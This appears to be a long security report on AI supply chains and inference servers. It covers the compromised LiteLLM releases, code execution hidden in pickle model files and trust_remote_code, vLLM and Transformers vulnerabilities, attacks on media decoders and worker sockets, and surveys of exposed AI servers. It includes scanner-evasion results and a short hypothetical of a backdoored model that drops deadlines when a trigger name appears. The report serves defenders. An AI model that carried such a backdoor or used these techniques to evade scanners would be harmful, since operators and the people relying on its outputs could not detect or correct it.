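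At 11:39 UTC, LiteLLM's release pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 as it would any other release. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that one line added to the build settings put three extra files in the package. Two of them ran whenever Python started. One stole credentials, including the provider keys in a LiteLLM gateway's database, and the other installed a background program that contacted the attacker every hour for new code to run. A single installation could therefore give the attacker lasting access.

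A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, 27 minutes after publication, but LiteLLM's staff learned of it only shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, about 1 hour and 44 minutes after publication. The container images had appeared at 11:46 and stayed up until 14:20, because it was early morning in California and the maintainers had to wake the people with access to that registry. The official image had been the safe choice in March, but in October it carried the malware under tags including "latest" and "main-stable".

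### Why the March repairs failed

After the March attack, LiteLLM's maintainers rebuilt their release pipeline. They planned separate environments for tests, security scans and publishing, fixed versions for the pipeline's tools, and signatures that would let users recognise a genuine release. They replaced fixed PyPI passwords with Trusted Publishers, a system in which PyPI issues a short-lived token to an approved pipeline for each release. Version 1.83.0, published on March 30, was the first release from the new pipeline.

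These measures make it harder for someone who steals a publishing password to upload a package from outside. The October attacker did not need a password, because an intruder who controls the pipeline also gets its short-lived tokens and signatures. The signature on 1.107.0 was genuine, but it showed only where the release had been built. The approval rule had a similar weakness because it counted accounts, and one intruder held several.

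The March clean-up had also focused on publishing credentials. In October, pipeline jobs could still access engineers' personal GitHub tokens, even though static secrets in the pipeline had been one of the three causes of the first compromise. The most damaging failure was that the team did not revoke a key it knew had leaked.

Comparing the package with its source would have exposed the October release despite its valid signature. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a guide that Mozilla.ai published after the March attack, treats a mismatch between the two as a warning sign. Singh found that the official tag for 1.107.0 pointed to code labelled 1.108.0, and that no public version of the source contained the extra build setting. But requiring an exact match would also produce false alarms, because LiteLLM's genuine releases contain small edits that are missing from the public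 source.

In October, the maintainers first locked their public registries, removed all but one trusted account from the GitHub organisation, and began revoking every token for their internal systems. They replaced their signing key on October 23. Since November 15, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, so there is no key to steal, but a hijacked pipeline could still sign a malicious release. Preventing a repeat depends more on keeping owner-level tokens out of automated systems and on placing the final approval where no GitHub account can disable it.

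### Updating at once or waiting

LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to publish fixes faster, which removed one obstacle for the attacker. Users face a similar conflict between avoiding tampered releases and patching known flaws.

PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days. In April 2026, the installer uv already supported cooldowns, and PyPI expected pip 26.1 to support them too. A three-hour wait would have avoided both LiteLLM compromises, and a one-day wait would also have avoided the compromised telnyx package, which stayed up the longest of the three, at 3 hours and 42 minutes. A longer wait guards against malicious packages that take longer to discover. Torchtriton stayed up for about five days, so even a three-day wait would have been too short.

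For an operator with no waiting period, the risk depends on how often it installs. Someone who fetches the newest version once a day, at a random time, had about an 11% chance of receiving one of the March releases and a 7% chance of receiving the October one, or roughly a one in six chance of receiving at least one of them. A company whose automated systems reinstall LiteLLM every hour would have received a March release and the October one.

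Waiting to install a new release prolongs exposure when that release repairs a flaw. Sysdig recorded the first attack on LMDeploy 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. If a fix and its advisory came out together and an attack followed after the same interval, an operator who updates daily but installs only releases at least three days old would get the fix 72 to 96 hours after its release, which is always too late. About half of those who update daily without waiting would get it in time. Operators who followed LMDeploy directly had longer, because the maintainers had posted the advisory on their own page three days before it reached the database.

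Within a few weeks, LiteLLM's users faced both malware in newer releases and a vulnerability in an older one. In March the maintainers advised them to return to version 1.82.6 or earlier, which was free of malware. But 1.82.6 had a flaw in how the gateway checks keys, CVE-2026-42208, which LiteLLM says was not fixed until version 1.83.7. Users who went back to 1.82.6 and did not upgrade later remained exposed to that flaw.

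One compromise is to delay ordinary releases and let security fixes through immediately, as Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, do by default. But an attacker who controls a project can exploit this exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. It is safer to make exceptions only for flaws listed in a database that someone outside the project reviews, although the review takes time. A rule tied to GitHub's main database would have let LMDeploy's fix through no sooner than an ordinary three-day wait would have.

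Some developers object that if everybody waits to install new releases, nobody will discover the malware. The March case partly supports this, because an ordinary user found the problem when his computer froze. In October, however, a security researcher reported the release within half an hour, and companies that scan new packages have no reason to wait. Malware that stays inactive for a week could go unnoticed by users who watch only for strange behaviour, but a scanner can still find its code on the first day.

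In *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) give the maintainers' view of this conflict. Like Google's threat analysts, they worry that AI helps attackers learn about a flaw from its published fix. LiteLLM therefore distributes fixes for its most severe flaws privately first, and publishes the fix and the advisory after organisations have had time to upgrade. This helps those with access to the private registry but leaves everyone else unknowingly vulnerable for longer. The plan also depends on nobody leaking the private version or using it to work out an attack.

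Most operators should wait a few days before installing routine releases, but decide on security fixes the same day. A fix for a component that handles requests from outsiders should skip the wait, preferably after someone has checked that the advisory is genuine and that the change matches it. If that check takes time, blocking the vulnerable feature can protect the server until the fix is installed.

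### What each defence would have done

An exact pin would have protected users from both malicious releases unless they changed the pin while those releases were available. Pinning also has to cover transitive dependencies, because a project that pins only its direct dependencies may still receive a new LiteLLM release through an agent framework.

Hash checking strengthens a version pin because the installer refuses any file whose hash differs from the recorded one, even if the name and version match. PyPI recommends lock files, which list the exact version and hash of every package, and notes that the common command "pip freeze" records only versions. Hash checking doesn't protect someone who created the lock file during the attack, because the recorded hash would be that of the malware.

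The same principle applies to pipelines and containers, where it is easier to point an existing name at different content. Identifying build tools by the hash of their source would have protected pipelines from the redirected Trivy tags, and identifying container images by hash would have kept the October image off servers that requested "main-stable". Waiting periods in pip and uv cover only Python packages, so images need a separate rule.

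Maintainers have different defences. A token that could only open pull requests in selected repositories would have limited the October intruder to proposing changes. In March, short-lived tokens would have left little for the poisoned scanner to steal that was of any value, provided the scanner ran separately from the publishing step.

| Defence | March 2026 | October 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
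| Exact version pins | Effective unless updated during the attack | Effective unless updated during the attack | Fixes don't arrive by themselves |
| Hashes in a lock file | No gain over a pin on PyPI; would have stopped the redirected Trivy tags | No gain over a pin on PyPI; would have stopped the moved image tags | New hashes to record at every update |
| Three-day wait | Effective | Effective on PyPI; images need their own rule | Fixes arrive three days later unless exempt |
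| Short-lived publishing tokens | Effective if scans run separately | No effect | Changes to the pipeline |
| Narrowly scoped tokens | Effective if the scanner had no right to publish | Would have blocked the route to the release settings | More tokens to create and track |

None of these defences can recover a secret that has already been stolen. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed a March version to replace every credential on the affected system, including cloud keys, database passwords and keys in configuration files. Removing the package is quick, but an operator without a list of those credentials can easily miss one, as LiteLLM's staff did in May.

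## Model files that run code when loaded

Loading a downloaded model can run a stranger's code, even at a company that pins every Python package and waits three days before each update. The code may be inside the weights file or in a Python file beside it, and it can run before anyone sends the model a request.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

Python programs hold a trained model in memory as an object that combines the weights with layers and settings. Many programs save this object with pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object rather than a copy of it, and Python carries out those instructions when it loads the file.

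*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small virtual machine inside Python runs these instructions in order. Some instructions put a simple value, such as a number or text, on a stack. Others import a Python function or class by name and put it on the stack. Others take a function and its arguments off the stack, call the function and put the result back. Whatever is on top of the stack when the instructions end is the loaded object.

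Libraries have good reasons to put function calls in pickle files. For example, a table of weights may keep its numbers in a separate file, so its class can name a function that reads them back in. When the program saves the model, pickle records the function's name and arguments, and the loader later calls the function. But an ordinary loader doesn't check what the function does, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands with all the permissions of the program loading the model. Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. Some inference servers also exchange pickled objects over a network, which exposes them to the same attack from anyone who can reach the connection.

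Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues checked the file formats in 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. About 44.9% contained a pickle file, and about 21% offered the model only as pickle. These shares may have changed since, but monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising at the time.

Large developers now usually publish their language models in safer formats, but others often reintroduce pickle files when they adapt those models. The researchers found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings.

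### Python files in the model repository

Running a model requires both its weights and its architecture, the sequence of calculations that uses them. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes code for the well-known architectures. A developer who invents a new one can put Python files in the model's repository, where config.json specifies which of them to import.

Transformers is meant to import such files only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option to true, and it is false by default. Once imported, the files run as ordinary Python code, which can read passwords or open network connections.

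In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). They ran several code checkers on the files that could execute during loading. Bandit, which checks Python code for insecure practices, flagged 7.7% of these repositories, mostly for minor issues. A search for known malware patterns matched 7%, but most matches were for a harmless 3D file format. The results suggest careless programming much more than deliberate attacks.

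Hosting platforms offer little protection if the code is malicious. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the study's five platforms that automatically scanned uploads for security problems, and none of the five isolated custom code while it ran. In about 600 developer discussions reviewed for the study, many people thought trust_remote_code only allowed the library to read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning the repository to one revision. Pinning keeps the code from changing after someone has reviewed it, but the pinned code still runs.

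### Three vLLM flaws that bypassed the operator's refusal

vLLM has the same option, and an operator who leaves it off expects the server to refuse a repository's code. In the first half of 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed three flaws that allowed code to run anyway.

OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) describes CVE-2026-22807, published on January 21 with a severity score of 8.8. While determining a model's architecture, vLLM imported the Python files listed in the model's configuration without checking `trust_remote_code`. The code ran as the server started, so an attacker who controlled the repository or folder from which the operator loaded the model could run code without access to the server's API. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0.

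That fix did not cover CVE-2026-27893, which became public in March and also scored 8.8. Some models consist of several parts that vLLM loads separately. The files for two model families, NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5, hardcoded trust_remote_code=True when loading a part, so the operator's setting had no effect. According to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), two earlier fixes missed these lines because each dealt with a different code path. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes what appears to be the same flaw under another number, so a scanner may count it twice.

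vLLM fixed the hard-coded setting in version 0.18.0, but other companies ship vLLM inside their own products and have to pass the fix on. The change history at NVD, the National Vulnerability Database, shows Red Hat adding a further security update for the flaw on July 10, more than three months after its disclosure.

CVE-2026-41523, disclosed in June with a score of 7.5, involved a different check. A model's configuration can name an activation function, a mathematical function the model applies to its results. vLLM looked up this name among the installed Python modules and called whatever it found. To make this safe, a developer had added a line requiring the name to belong to PyTorch's neural-network modules.

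The line was an assert statement, which programmers use to catch their own mistakes during development. Python removes all assert statements when it runs in optimised mode, so an operator who turned on that mode to save a little memory and processing time also removed the check. According to the vLLM advisory, reproduced in vuln.today's *vLLM CVE-2026-41523* (2026), the operator also had to load a malicious model, and the model had to be a cross-encoder, a type that scores or classifies text. Few servers will have met all three conditions. Version 0.22.0 replaced the assert statement with an ordinary conditional check, and that version and later ones fix all three flaws.

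Bandit flags assert statements as low-severity issues. These flags made up 78% of its warnings about the Hugging Face repositories that Siddiq and colleagues studied. Most are harmless, so a reviewer who hides low-severity warnings saves a lot of time but would also miss a mistake like this one.

All three flaws arose because information from an untrusted repository determined what vLLM would import, and safety depended on a separate check at each place this could happen. One place had no check, two used a hardcoded answer instead of the operator's setting, and one had a check that could disappear. Fixing one place doesn't fix the others. vLLM's function for turning a name into a Python object has about 20 callers and does no checking of its own, so any new caller can repeat the mistake. It would be safer to send every such import through one function that always checks the operator's setting.

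### The same weakness in Transformers

Transformers, which many other programs use to load models, had similar flaws. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, which the company reported in February 2026. When Transformers opened a model, it copied almost every field in config.json into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use. One of these could name a repository containing faster attention code, which Transformers then downloaded and imported without checking trust_remote_code.

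The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only on machines that also had the optional kernels package. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions during the 187 days before the fix. The kernels package had about 1.7 million downloads in that time, which is a much better guide to how many installations were at risk. Neither figure is a count of machines, and the second may omit copies in ready-made container images.

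Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, within ten days of the report. The release notes listed "a security vulnerability" among routine repairs and gave no severity. The CVE record appeared 81 days later, on May 24. Until then, tools such as pip-audit and Dependabot had no record to match against. Vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations nearly three months after the fix.

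Another Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-5241, became public on June 3. It concerned LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026), version 5.2.0 of the library read the trust_remote_code setting for part of the model from the downloaded configuration file. The model's publisher could therefore enable remote code that the user had refused to allow.

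This record scores the flaw 9.6, while OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) scores it 7.7. The higher score is based on an easy attack by someone without an account, and the lower one on a difficult attack by someone with basic access. A company that reserves its fastest response for critical flaws would treat this one as urgent only if its scanner used the record with the higher score.

### Formats that store only numbers

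Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to replace pickle. A safetensors file holds the weights and their names, types and dimensions. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a loader only has to read numbers into memory. Independent security audits have supported the format's safety. GGUF, a format that llama.cpp and similar programs use, is not known to allow dangerous operations either.

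Other libraries have their own alternatives to pickle. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a "safe mode", and that scikit-learn, a library for simpler statistical models, can use a format called Skops. Both describe a model in structured text.

Hugging Face runs a tool that converts pickle models to the safetensors format and offers the result to their owners as a pull request. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that owners had not accepted 83.5% of these requests. Owners who do convert a model often keep the pickle file for older programs, so an operator should make sure the loader accepts only safetensors files.

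A model repository can be unsafe even if its weights file is safe. The two Transformers flaws and the three in vLLM worked through configuration files or Python code, so they could affect a model whose weights were in safetensors format. Operators who want to run no outside code must also avoid models that need their own Python files, including some with new architectures.

### Restricted loading

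PyTorch offers a restricted loader for models that exist only as pickle files. It carries out the usual instructions but refuses any function or class not on a short list of approved ones. PyTorch has used it by default since version 2.6.

Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that the loader would reject at least one model in 15.4% of them. The affected repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Users can approve more functions, but must then judge which ones are safe. Some libraries avoid this inconvenience by turning off the restriction for everyone. The text-analysis library flair does this, and its popular model for finding names in English text won't load otherwise.

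PickleBall describes a tool of the same name that reads a library's source code and lists approved functions for that library's models. In tests on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, the tool and PyTorch's loader both stopped every malicious model, but the tool loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones and PyTorch's loader 62.3%. All 95 harmless models that PyTorch rejected came from just four libraries, so how many harmless models restricted loading blocks depends greatly on which models an operator uses. The tool increased loading time by an average of 2.6%.

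The restricted loader can itself fail. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious model file run code even with the loader's restrictions on. Pluto Security gives its severity score as 9.8. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes a newer weakness. The loader stopped all 2,000 of the study's malicious models that used two types of attack, but only 39 of the 1,000 that used a third. The third type abused components the loader already trusted, so shortening the approved list would not necessarily have helped.

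### What scanners catch

A scanner examines a model file and warns the user if it looks malicious. Many scanners read the pickle instructions without running them and search for the names of dangerous functions. ModelTracer, a research tool, loads the model in a controlled environment and monitors it for suspicious requests to the operating system. Pradhan and colleagues tested both kinds of scanner, along with PyTorch's loader, on 85 malicious models from an earlier collection and 3,000 of their own.

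| Tool | Earlier malicious models caught (of 85) | New malicious models caught (of 3,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 85 | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| ModelTracer | 63 | 2,681 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 85 | 2,039 | 54 |

PickleScan and ModelScan did very well on attacks that resembled ones their developers had seen, but caught none of the new malicious models, which the researchers designed to evade scanners. Those results don't represent typical malicious uploads, but they do show that a careful attacker can get past both tools. Fickling's perfect score means little because it also flagged 94% of the harmless models. The researchers also uploaded samples to Hugging Face, where one type of attack got past all five scanners.

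Watching a model as it loads can catch fewer malicious models than scanning its file. On the PickleBall collection of 84 malicious models, ModelTracer missed 40, while ModelScan missed nine. ModelShield, a newer tool that also observes behaviour, missed 37 of the 84 but flagged no harmless models, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). Some of these misses have innocent explanations. For example, two files refer to another file that isn't in the collection, so their malicious code could not run.

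A scanner may also fail to reach a verdict. *Beyond F1* (2026) tested ModelScan on 135 groups of files whose status was known. Its verdicts were all correct, but it reached one for only 67 groups. It cleared 45 of the 65 harmless groups, so it must have flagged 22 of the 70 malicious ones. An operator who treated the absence of a warning as approval would have accepted the other 48 malicious groups.

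False alarms matter because malicious models are rare. On the PickleBall collection, ModelScan caught 89% of the malicious models and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If one model in 1,000 were malicious, scanning 1,000 models would produce about 63 false alarms and usually one real one. Staff who investigate dozens of harmless models for each real threat will be tempted to dismiss the warnings.

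These tools also concentrate on weights files. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and two other scanners on repositories with custom code, and none flagged anything in the Python files that run during loading. So although scanning is an easy way to remove known malware, a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe to load.

### Loading a model where it can do little harm

Settings and scanners have both failed often enough that operators should assume any unfamiliar model may run code. Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated container that holds no passwords and can't open outgoing connections. Loading a model doesn't require internet access if its files are already on disk.

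The isolation has to continue after loading. An inference server usually answers requests in the same program that loaded the model, so malicious code can stay in memory and read customers' prompts. Blocking outgoing connections makes it harder for the code to send those prompts out, but it could still alter the answers.

For a pickle model with a standard architecture, an operator can remove the code by converting the weights to safetensors on a disposable machine and moving only the new file to production. The conversion must be isolated because it normally loads the pickle file. For other models, the operator can keep reviewed copies on an internal server and block production machines from downloading anything else. This takes staff time for every new model and update.

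Isolation won't protect employees who try out models on their own computers. Pluto Security describes a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that reached the top of the site's trending list in 2026 and was downloaded about 244,000 times in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole browser data, passwords and cryptocurrency. Users had to start the program themselves, so there were probably far fewer victims than downloads.

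### Safe files and unsafe behaviour

A file that contains only numbers can still hold a harmful model, because the numbers determine the model's answers. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when a particular input appears. Backdoors are among the threats in the database that Nguyen and colleagues used.

Suppose the insurer downloads a model that summarises letters correctly but leaves out the claimant's deadline whenever a certain law firm's name appears. The weights can be in safetensors format and the repository may contain no Python files. Restricted loading and file scanners would not catch this, because the model runs no code of its own. A signature could confirm who published the model but not how they trained it. The insurer can test the model on its own letters before using it, but unless one of them mentions that law firm, the summaries will look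 correct.

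## Inference servers and the ways they are broken into

An inference server accepts text, images, audio and video from people its operator may not know, and it has direct access to the model's weights and every customer's prompts. Attackers can break in through the inputs they send or through the connections between the server's components.

### The parts of an inference server

The public interface is a web server, which in vLLM normally listens on port 8000. Different addresses on the server let callers run the model, pause it, count tokens or check how busy it is. A development mode adds several more, including one that lets callers run any function inside the engine. vLLM's developers leave that mode off by default and warn operators never to use it in production. Operators can also open a second interface, which uses the gRPC protocol and has no login or encryption.

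Images, audio and video arrive compressed, so a decoder has to turn them into numbers before the model can use them. vLLM relies on older libraries for this. PIL decodes images, and OpenCV decodes video with its own bundled copy of FFmpeg, a widely used media program. Much of this code is in C or C++, where a mistake can let a program write past the memory set aside for a piece of data.

The API server, the scheduler in the engine core and the GPU workers exchange messages through sockets, the software endpoints of a connection. When a model is too large for one machine, some of these messages cross a network, as does any part of the KV cache that one machine passes to another.

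### Memory errors in media decoders

CVE-2026-22778 let an outsider take over a vLLM server by sending it a link to a video. The attack depended on two flaws. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* traces the first to PIL, whose error message for an unreadable image contained a memory address. vLLM returned that message to whoever submitted the image.

Operating systems place a program's data at random positions in memory so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which address to target. MITRE's official record *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes a flaw that leaked an address, cutting the number of possible positions from about 4 billion to about eight.

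The other flaw was in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also be used for video frames. The decoder stores brightness and colour in separate areas of memory, and the colour areas are smaller. It let the file determine which data went in which area and didn't check that the data would fit. Brightness data could therefore overflow a colour area and overwrite adjacent memory, which gave an attacker a way to run code.

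GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists vLLM versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 as affected and gives a severity score of 9.8. A standard installation requires no key, and setting one didn't help, because the attack also worked through the SageMaker-compatible address, which the key doesn't cover. Servers without a video model were not at risk. OX Security's headline figure of millions of servers is hard to support. The company cites more than 3 million vLLM downloads a month, but one machine can account for many downloads, and the share of servers that handle video is unknown. MITRE's record listed no known exploitation on February 3, though that was a day after publication.

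Version 0.14.1 removed memory addresses from the error messages and moved to a patched release of OpenCV. Operators who couldn't update could disable video models. Because FFmpeg was bundled inside OpenCV, a list of installed Python packages would not have shown it. Running the decoders in a separate process with no access to keys or weights would reduce the damage from similar flaws, but the server would then have to copy every decoded video between processes.

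### Unsafe messages between worker processes

Worker processes written in Python often send each other objects, and pickle is the easiest way to serialize them. ZeroMQ, a popular messaging library, has a Python function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. As with model files, unpickling can run code, so anyone who can connect to a socket read with this function can take over the process that reads it.

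*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that the security company Oligo found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in a series of inference servers. The projects responded in different ways.

| Project | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a new engine the default |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message |
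| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes as of November 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix as of November 2025 |

This is partly because developers copied the code. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence of copying is less specific for Nvidia, whose developers may have made the same mistake on their own.

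Copied code is harder to track than a dependency. If SGLang had installed vLLM as a package, tools such as pip-audit would have warned its users when vLLM's CVE appeared. Nothing links a pasted file to its original, so each project that copies the code needs its own CVE before its users receive a warning, and neither SGLang nor Sarathi-Serve had one.

Lumelsky counts the vLLM flaw as fixed, but it appears to be the one in vLLM's retired engine that, according to OSV, the developers decided not to repair. The new default engine protected most users, but anyone who switched the old one back on still ran the unsafe code.

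The two kinds of repair also protect against different attackers. JSON and msgpack hold only data, so a malicious message can't make the receiver call a function. Nvidia's developers used an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver rejects any message with the wrong code, which blocks attackers who don't have the key. But every legitimate worker has the key, so if the messages are still pickled, an attacker who takes over one worker can use it to take over the others.

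Severity scores for these flaws vary because they depend on how easily the scorer thinks an attacker can reach the socket. The Hacker News (2025) gives two scores for the Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. The mistake has also continued to appear since it was publicized. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, notes that another inference server, LightLLM, was found in September 2026 to unpickle messages from untrusted senders. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a similarly severe flaw in LMCache, a program that manages KV caches.

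Connections between machines can be unsafe even when they don't use pickle. llama.cpp includes an RPC server, which lets one machine pass calculations to another. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a flaw in this server that became public on November 26, with a severity score of 9.3. The server didn't properly check where it was writing when a message referred to an empty table of numbers, so anyone who could connect could overwrite memory and possibly run code. The flaw affects builds from b11450 up to, but not including, b12658. At the time, public exploit databases held no code for it, and the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws didn't list it. Operators who run a model on a single machine don't need the RPC server.

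### Servers that fetch any address

Like LMDeploy, vLLM had a flaw that let users direct the server to machines inside the operator's network. The flaw was in vLLM's batch runner, which processes a prepared file of requests. NVD's *CVE-2026-34753 Detail* traces it to a download function that accepted any web address, in versions from 0.16.0 until the fix in 0.19.0. Suppose the insurer transcribes recorded phone calls overnight, and outside brokers submit the addresses of their recordings through a web form. A broker could enter the address of an internal database or of the cloud provider's metadata service, and the batch runner would send the request from inside the insurer's network.

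OSV's *CVE-2026-34753* (2026), published on April 6, scores the flaw at 5.4 (medium), compared with 7.5 for LMDeploy's flaw. The lower score assumes that the attacker already has some access and learns only a little. The score is reasonable where employees write the batch files themselves, but it is too low for the insurer in this example, because outsiders supply the addresses and a metadata service may return credentials.

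Since the fix, vLLM checks addresses in batch transcription requests against the same list of approved domains it uses for media in live requests. The operator has to supply that list. Without one, according to vLLM's security page, users can still direct the server to internal machines or make it download enormous files. An approved site can also redirect the server to another address, so the developers suggest turning off redirects. With the list in place, users can no longer paste a link from any website. The insurer could have brokers upload recordings directly, so that the server doesn't need to fetch anything. Sysdig's advice to limit outgoing connections applies here too.

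### Requests that use up the server

An attacker can also disable a server by making it run out of memory. A small compressed image file can use a huge amount of memory when decoded, so PIL normally refuses to open any image with too many pixels. This limit is a single setting shared by all code in the same Python process.

Ferris traces CVE-2026-116177 to the part of vLLM that prepares images for the Nemotron-VL models. At startup, this code changed PIL's limit for the whole process. An outsider without a key could then send specially made images until the server ran out of memory. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 and affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x. Version 0.25.0 fixes it.

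Ferris wrote on October 26 that vLLM had patched the flaw that week. But vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* was out by August 29, so the repaired version must be older than that. Operators who updated over the summer were protected before the flaw became widely known, but those waiting for a security warning had no reason to hurry for at least two months after the fix existed.

Ferris points out that a score of 7.5 can understate the harm, because inference servers often run on expensive GPU machines and many of their jobs can't easily resume after a crash. All customers sharing the server also lose their requests at once.

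Upload size limits can fail when a file expands during decoding or when the server checks its size too late. Corgea's *vLLM* describes a test on vLLM 0.19.0, which limited audio uploads to 25 MB but didn't limit the size of the decoded audio. A 25 MB file expanded roughly 600 times, to about 14.9 GB. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55646 Detail*, vLLM 0.22.0 read the whole upload into memory before checking whether it exceeded 25 MB.

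Developers sometimes switch off a dangerous feature without repairing it. vLLM can accept embeddings, inputs that a user has already converted into numbers. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) reports that an earlier fix only turned this feature off by default, so operators who turned it on before version 0.13.0 remained open to crashes and possibly to memory corruption. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards for another flaw, which let users send an unlimited number of video frames.

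vLLM now has separate limits for many kinds of input, before and after decoding.

| Input | Default limit before decoding | Default limit after decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Any file fetched from the web | 256 MB | Depends on the type |
| Picture | As above if fetched | About 179 million pixels, or 680 MB |
| Audio | 25 MB | 10 minutes of sound and 256 MiB |
| Embeddings | None listed | 2 GiB |

Each limit applies to one item, so twenty pictures of the largest permitted size sent together would still need about 13.6 GB. Operators who serve the public should therefore lower the limits to what their users need and restrict how many requests each user can send at once. They can set the request restriction in a reverse proxy.

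Other inference servers have the same problem. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-112082* (2026) describes a flaw in SGLang's scheduler, published on October 19, that can take down servers running versions up to 0.5.19. Another OffSeq record, published on November 26, describes a flaw in LMDeploy versions 0.9.0 to 0.18.0. Anyone could exhaust the server's memory without logging in, through an address that LMDeploy uses to prepare connections between machines.

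### How many AI servers are open to the internet

All these attacks require a connection to the server, and several companies have tried to count how many servers accept one from anywhere. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reported on September 11 that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which makes visitors log in before the web server will answer.

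Mysterium sells privacy software and benefits from public concern about exposed systems, so independent counts are valuable. Censys (2026), a company that continuously scans the internet, announced in October that exposed AI infrastructure had grown by 63% in nine months. At that rate, it would nearly double in a year. By comparison, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a 4% rise in exposed industrial control systems. The total number of AI servers has also grown, so the increase in exposure doesn't show that operators have become more careless. But published flaws and hacking campaigns have hardly reduced exposure, according to *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026).

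An open port is weak evidence of danger because it shows only that some program accepts connections, not which program it is or what an outsider can make it do. The program's first response can often identify it. Lumelsky's team searched for the bytes that ZeroMQ sends at the start of a connection and found thousands of exposed sockets. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and a socket is vulnerable to the pickle attack only if the program behind it unpickles what it receives.

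A missing login page is ambiguous too. vLLM answers health checks without a key even when it requires one to run the model through the usual addresses, so a scanner that tries the wrong address could record the server as unprotected. Some exposed servers are decoys, like Sysdig's. But a scan from the internet misses every server that an attacker could reach only from inside a company.

*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) describes a search with a stricter standard on a much smaller scale. It covered home routers and similar devices that use IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. The researchers counted a server only if the program's response identified it and they found evidence of a model behind it. They confirmed one exposed Ollama server. Routers seldom run language models, so the result is almost no use for estimating the total, and the researchers warn against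 reading it as a sign that exposure is rare.

The best evidence that strangers use open servers comes from the security company Rapid7. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that the company scanned for open AI servers on November 10 and read the model list on each of the 7,675 Ollama servers it found. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list contained signs of outside access. Visitors had left marker entries on 3,091 servers, and some of these entries contained the server's own network address. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare numerical address instead of a normal model library. These two counts add up to more than 4,209, so at least 699 servers had both kinds of trace.

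A marker may mean only that an automated program tested whether it could add a model. It still shows that the server let a stranger change something, which counting open ports cannot establish. The true share of servers that strangers have accessed may be higher, because a visitor who only uses an existing model leaves no marker in the server's list of models.

### Ports meant for private networks

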